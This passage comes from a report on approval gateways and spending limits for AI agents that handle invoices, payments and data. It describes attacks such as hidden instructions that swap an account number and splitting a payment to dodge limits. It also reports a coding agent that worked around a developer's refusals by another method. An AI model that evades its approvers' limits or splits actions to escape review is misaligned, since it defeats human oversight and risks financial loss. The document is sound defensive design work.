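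An attacker who controls the agent could exploit the handover by sending a request when the manager is away and a less experienced deputy is on duty. The deputy should therefore see that the manager didn't answer, and should be someone the company already trusts to approve that class of action.

Silence counts as consent only for an agent's own work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also accepts silence for medium-risk actions, which become final unless the user cancels within about 30 seconds. A manager in a meeting will miss that window, so this rule is safe only if she can still undo the action afterward.

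### The invoice, with numbers

Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a month. It caps routine payments at 5,000 euros each and lets the finance manager, acting alone, release up to 10,000 euros a day. Standing approvals cover 180 of the invoices, 16 more name known accounts but have no standing approval, and 4 name a new account.

If she spends 33 seconds on each request, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the 16 routine requests take about 9 minutes a month. If each new account takes 10 minutes because she has to call the supplier, the total is about 49 minutes. Reviewing all 200 invoices at 33 seconds each would take 110 minutes, without any calls to suppliers.

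The 4,800-euro invoice is under the cap and would be a routine payment if it used last quarter's account number. The new account number makes it serious, so the gateway sends a page to the manager's phone that shows the full number and a notice that the company has never paid this account. She calls the supplier on the phone number recorded before the invoice arrived.

If the supplier has changed banks, she signs and the money goes out once, to that account. If the supplier doesn't recognize the account, she refuses, without needing to know whether a fraudster sent the invoice, the agent misread a digit or a hidden instruction replaced the number. An invoice for 12,000 euros would exceed her limit and need a second approver too.

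If nobody answers before the request expires, the gateway refuses the payment and the agent can ask again. The company may owe a late fee, which is small compared with 4,800 euros.

Sorting actions into classes doesn't prevent every loss. If a genuine supplier billed 4,800 euros for goods he never delivered, the agent would pay his usual account without asking the manager. Preventing that would take a check of invoices against orders and deliveries rather than a better approval channel.

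Granting a standing approval is also an action, and the gateway can treat it as a single payment of the total it permits. An approval for 5,000 euros a month that expires after two months permits 10,000 euros, which the manager may grant alone. The same approval for a year permits 60,000 euros and needs a second person's approval. AWS likewise recommends matching standing approvals to risk, so that higher-risk actions either can't be covered by one or need it reconfirmed regularly.

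### Limits on totals

Because an agent can split a large action into small ones, the gateway also has to add them up. By default, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built counts everything a user's agents do except reading. If the total passes five actions or 200 dollars within 600 seconds, the gateway requires a fresh approval, even if a standing approval exists.

In the simulations, this limit stopped the agent that tried to send 500 dollars to a known payee in ten payments of 50 dollars.

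An agent that transferred 200 dollars every ten minutes could move 1,200 dollars an hour and 28,800 dollars a day without reaching the limit, unless another rule stopped it. European payment law avoids this problem because its count restarts only when the customer authenticates, not when time passes. A company can use both a short window to catch bursts and a running total that only a new approval resets.

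Whoever sets a spending limit also has to decide which payments count toward it. In the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asks whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or to each person authorized to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count separately. With agents, separate limits would let an attacker split spending among them. An attacker who controls ten agents, each with a limit of 200 dollars, can spend 2,000. It is safer to apply one limit to the total spent by every agent, session and payment method that draws on the same money.

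The system needs separate running totals for records sent, recipients and deleted files, as well as for money spent. Otherwise, an agent allowed to send one customer record to an outside partner could send the whole database one record at a time.

### Changes to approvers and channels

An attacker who can add an approver doesn't need to deceive the existing ones. At Cisco, the intruder needed only one accepted request before he could enroll his own devices. Any change to the approval system therefore belongs in the control class, even if it spends no money and can be reversed in a second. This includes new approvers and keys, new channels, higher caps, wider permissions for the agent and changes to the classification rules.

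*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* supports this ranking by putting actions that increase an agent's own powers at the top of its scale, above those that are merely irreversible. An example of the top category is changing the protection on a code branch, the setting that can require a review before new code is added.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and say that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges at all. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Logs belong in the control class because the company would use them to discover a false approval.

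Requiring two approvers and a delay is a burden for a small company, but control changes should be rare. If the finance manager is the only person who can approve payments, an outside accountant could be the second approver for control changes only.

Removing an approver has to be faster than adding one. If the manager's phone is stolen, the company can't wait a day for two signatures before it stops accepting her key. The company could let any employee suspend a key immediately but require the full procedure to restore it or enroll a replacement. The gateway also needs a reserve approver, or an attacker could suspend everyone's keys and block the payroll.

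### Accepting a stop from a weaker channel

A suspension, a stop or a refusal can come through a weaker channel than an approval because wrongly blocking an action does much less harm than wrongly approving one. Suppose wrongly releasing the 4,800-euro payment would lose all of it, while wrongly holding it for a day would cost 20 euros in late fees and staff time.

If q is the probability that a message really comes from the manager, the gateway should act on a stop when q × 4,800 is greater than (1 − q) × 20, which is true when q is above about 0.4 percent. It should act on an approval only when q is above about 99.6 percent, because a genuine approval saves 20 euros and a false one loses 4,800. A text message from the manager's number is easily reliable enough for a stop, but arguably not for an approval.

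The calculation assumes that a stop can prevent the loss and that an impostor's stop is as likely to block a harmful payment as to cause a costly delay to a harmless one. It also treats each stop separately, but a prankster can send a hundred false stops for free, and a competitor might do so during the busiest week of the year. The gateway could require the sender to log in after a few unverified stops in a day. Holding the payroll for a day would cost far more than 20 euros, so the company might always require a login to stop it.

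A message from a weakly authenticated channel should only be able to pause an action. Some actions that look like stops are themselves serious. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, for example, requires human approval to permanently block a bank account. Unverified refusals also shouldn't count toward a lockout, or an impostor could lock out the agent with three text messages.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems.

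Stopping one tool call may not keep an agent from pursuing the same task another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and used a different method. He couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits he had meant to set. The gateway could let the manager choose between refusing only this payment and refusing any payment for this invoice. An unclear stop should pause everything the agent is doing except reading.

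### How much to ask

Sorting actions into classes reduces the number of approval requests, but this alone did little to prevent attacks in the simulation of tiring approvers by Kodathala and colleagues. Attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions when the gateway requested approval only for amounts and new payees, compared with 35 percent when it requested approval for everything. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that no longer required approval and only about 6 from the approver's mistakes. Fewer requests made the approver much more reliable, but the list of actions requiring approval was too short for this to reduce successful attacks by much.

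The best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed the approver would tire, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a fresh approver accepts 5 percent of harmful requests, and that rate rises by a fixed number of percentage points with each earlier request. One policy asks about every action, so the harmful request comes after ten others. The other asks only about actions on a list, so the harmful request comes after two others, but one in five harmful actions is not on the list and runs without review.

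| Added by each earlier request | Attacks that succeed when asking about everything | Attacks that succeed when asking selectively |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 35 percent | 29 percent |
| 1 point | 15 percent | 26 percent |

Asking selectively works better than asking more often only if people tire quickly. Nobody has measured how quickly people tire when approving an agent's payments. In Yan's study, participants who answered ten requests blocked no more overreach than those who answered eighteen, so reducing the number of requests may not bring large gains.

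A company can improve its chances by making the list better rather than shorter. The serious class covers new recipients of any kind and restricted information, so it should catch some of the actions that a rule about amounts and payees lets through. This would probably add few requests, since the gateway's bound designs averaged 0.75 requests per task in harmless test tasks. The company could also send its approvers occasional planted errors, early and late in a busy morning, and use the results in place of the assumed rates.
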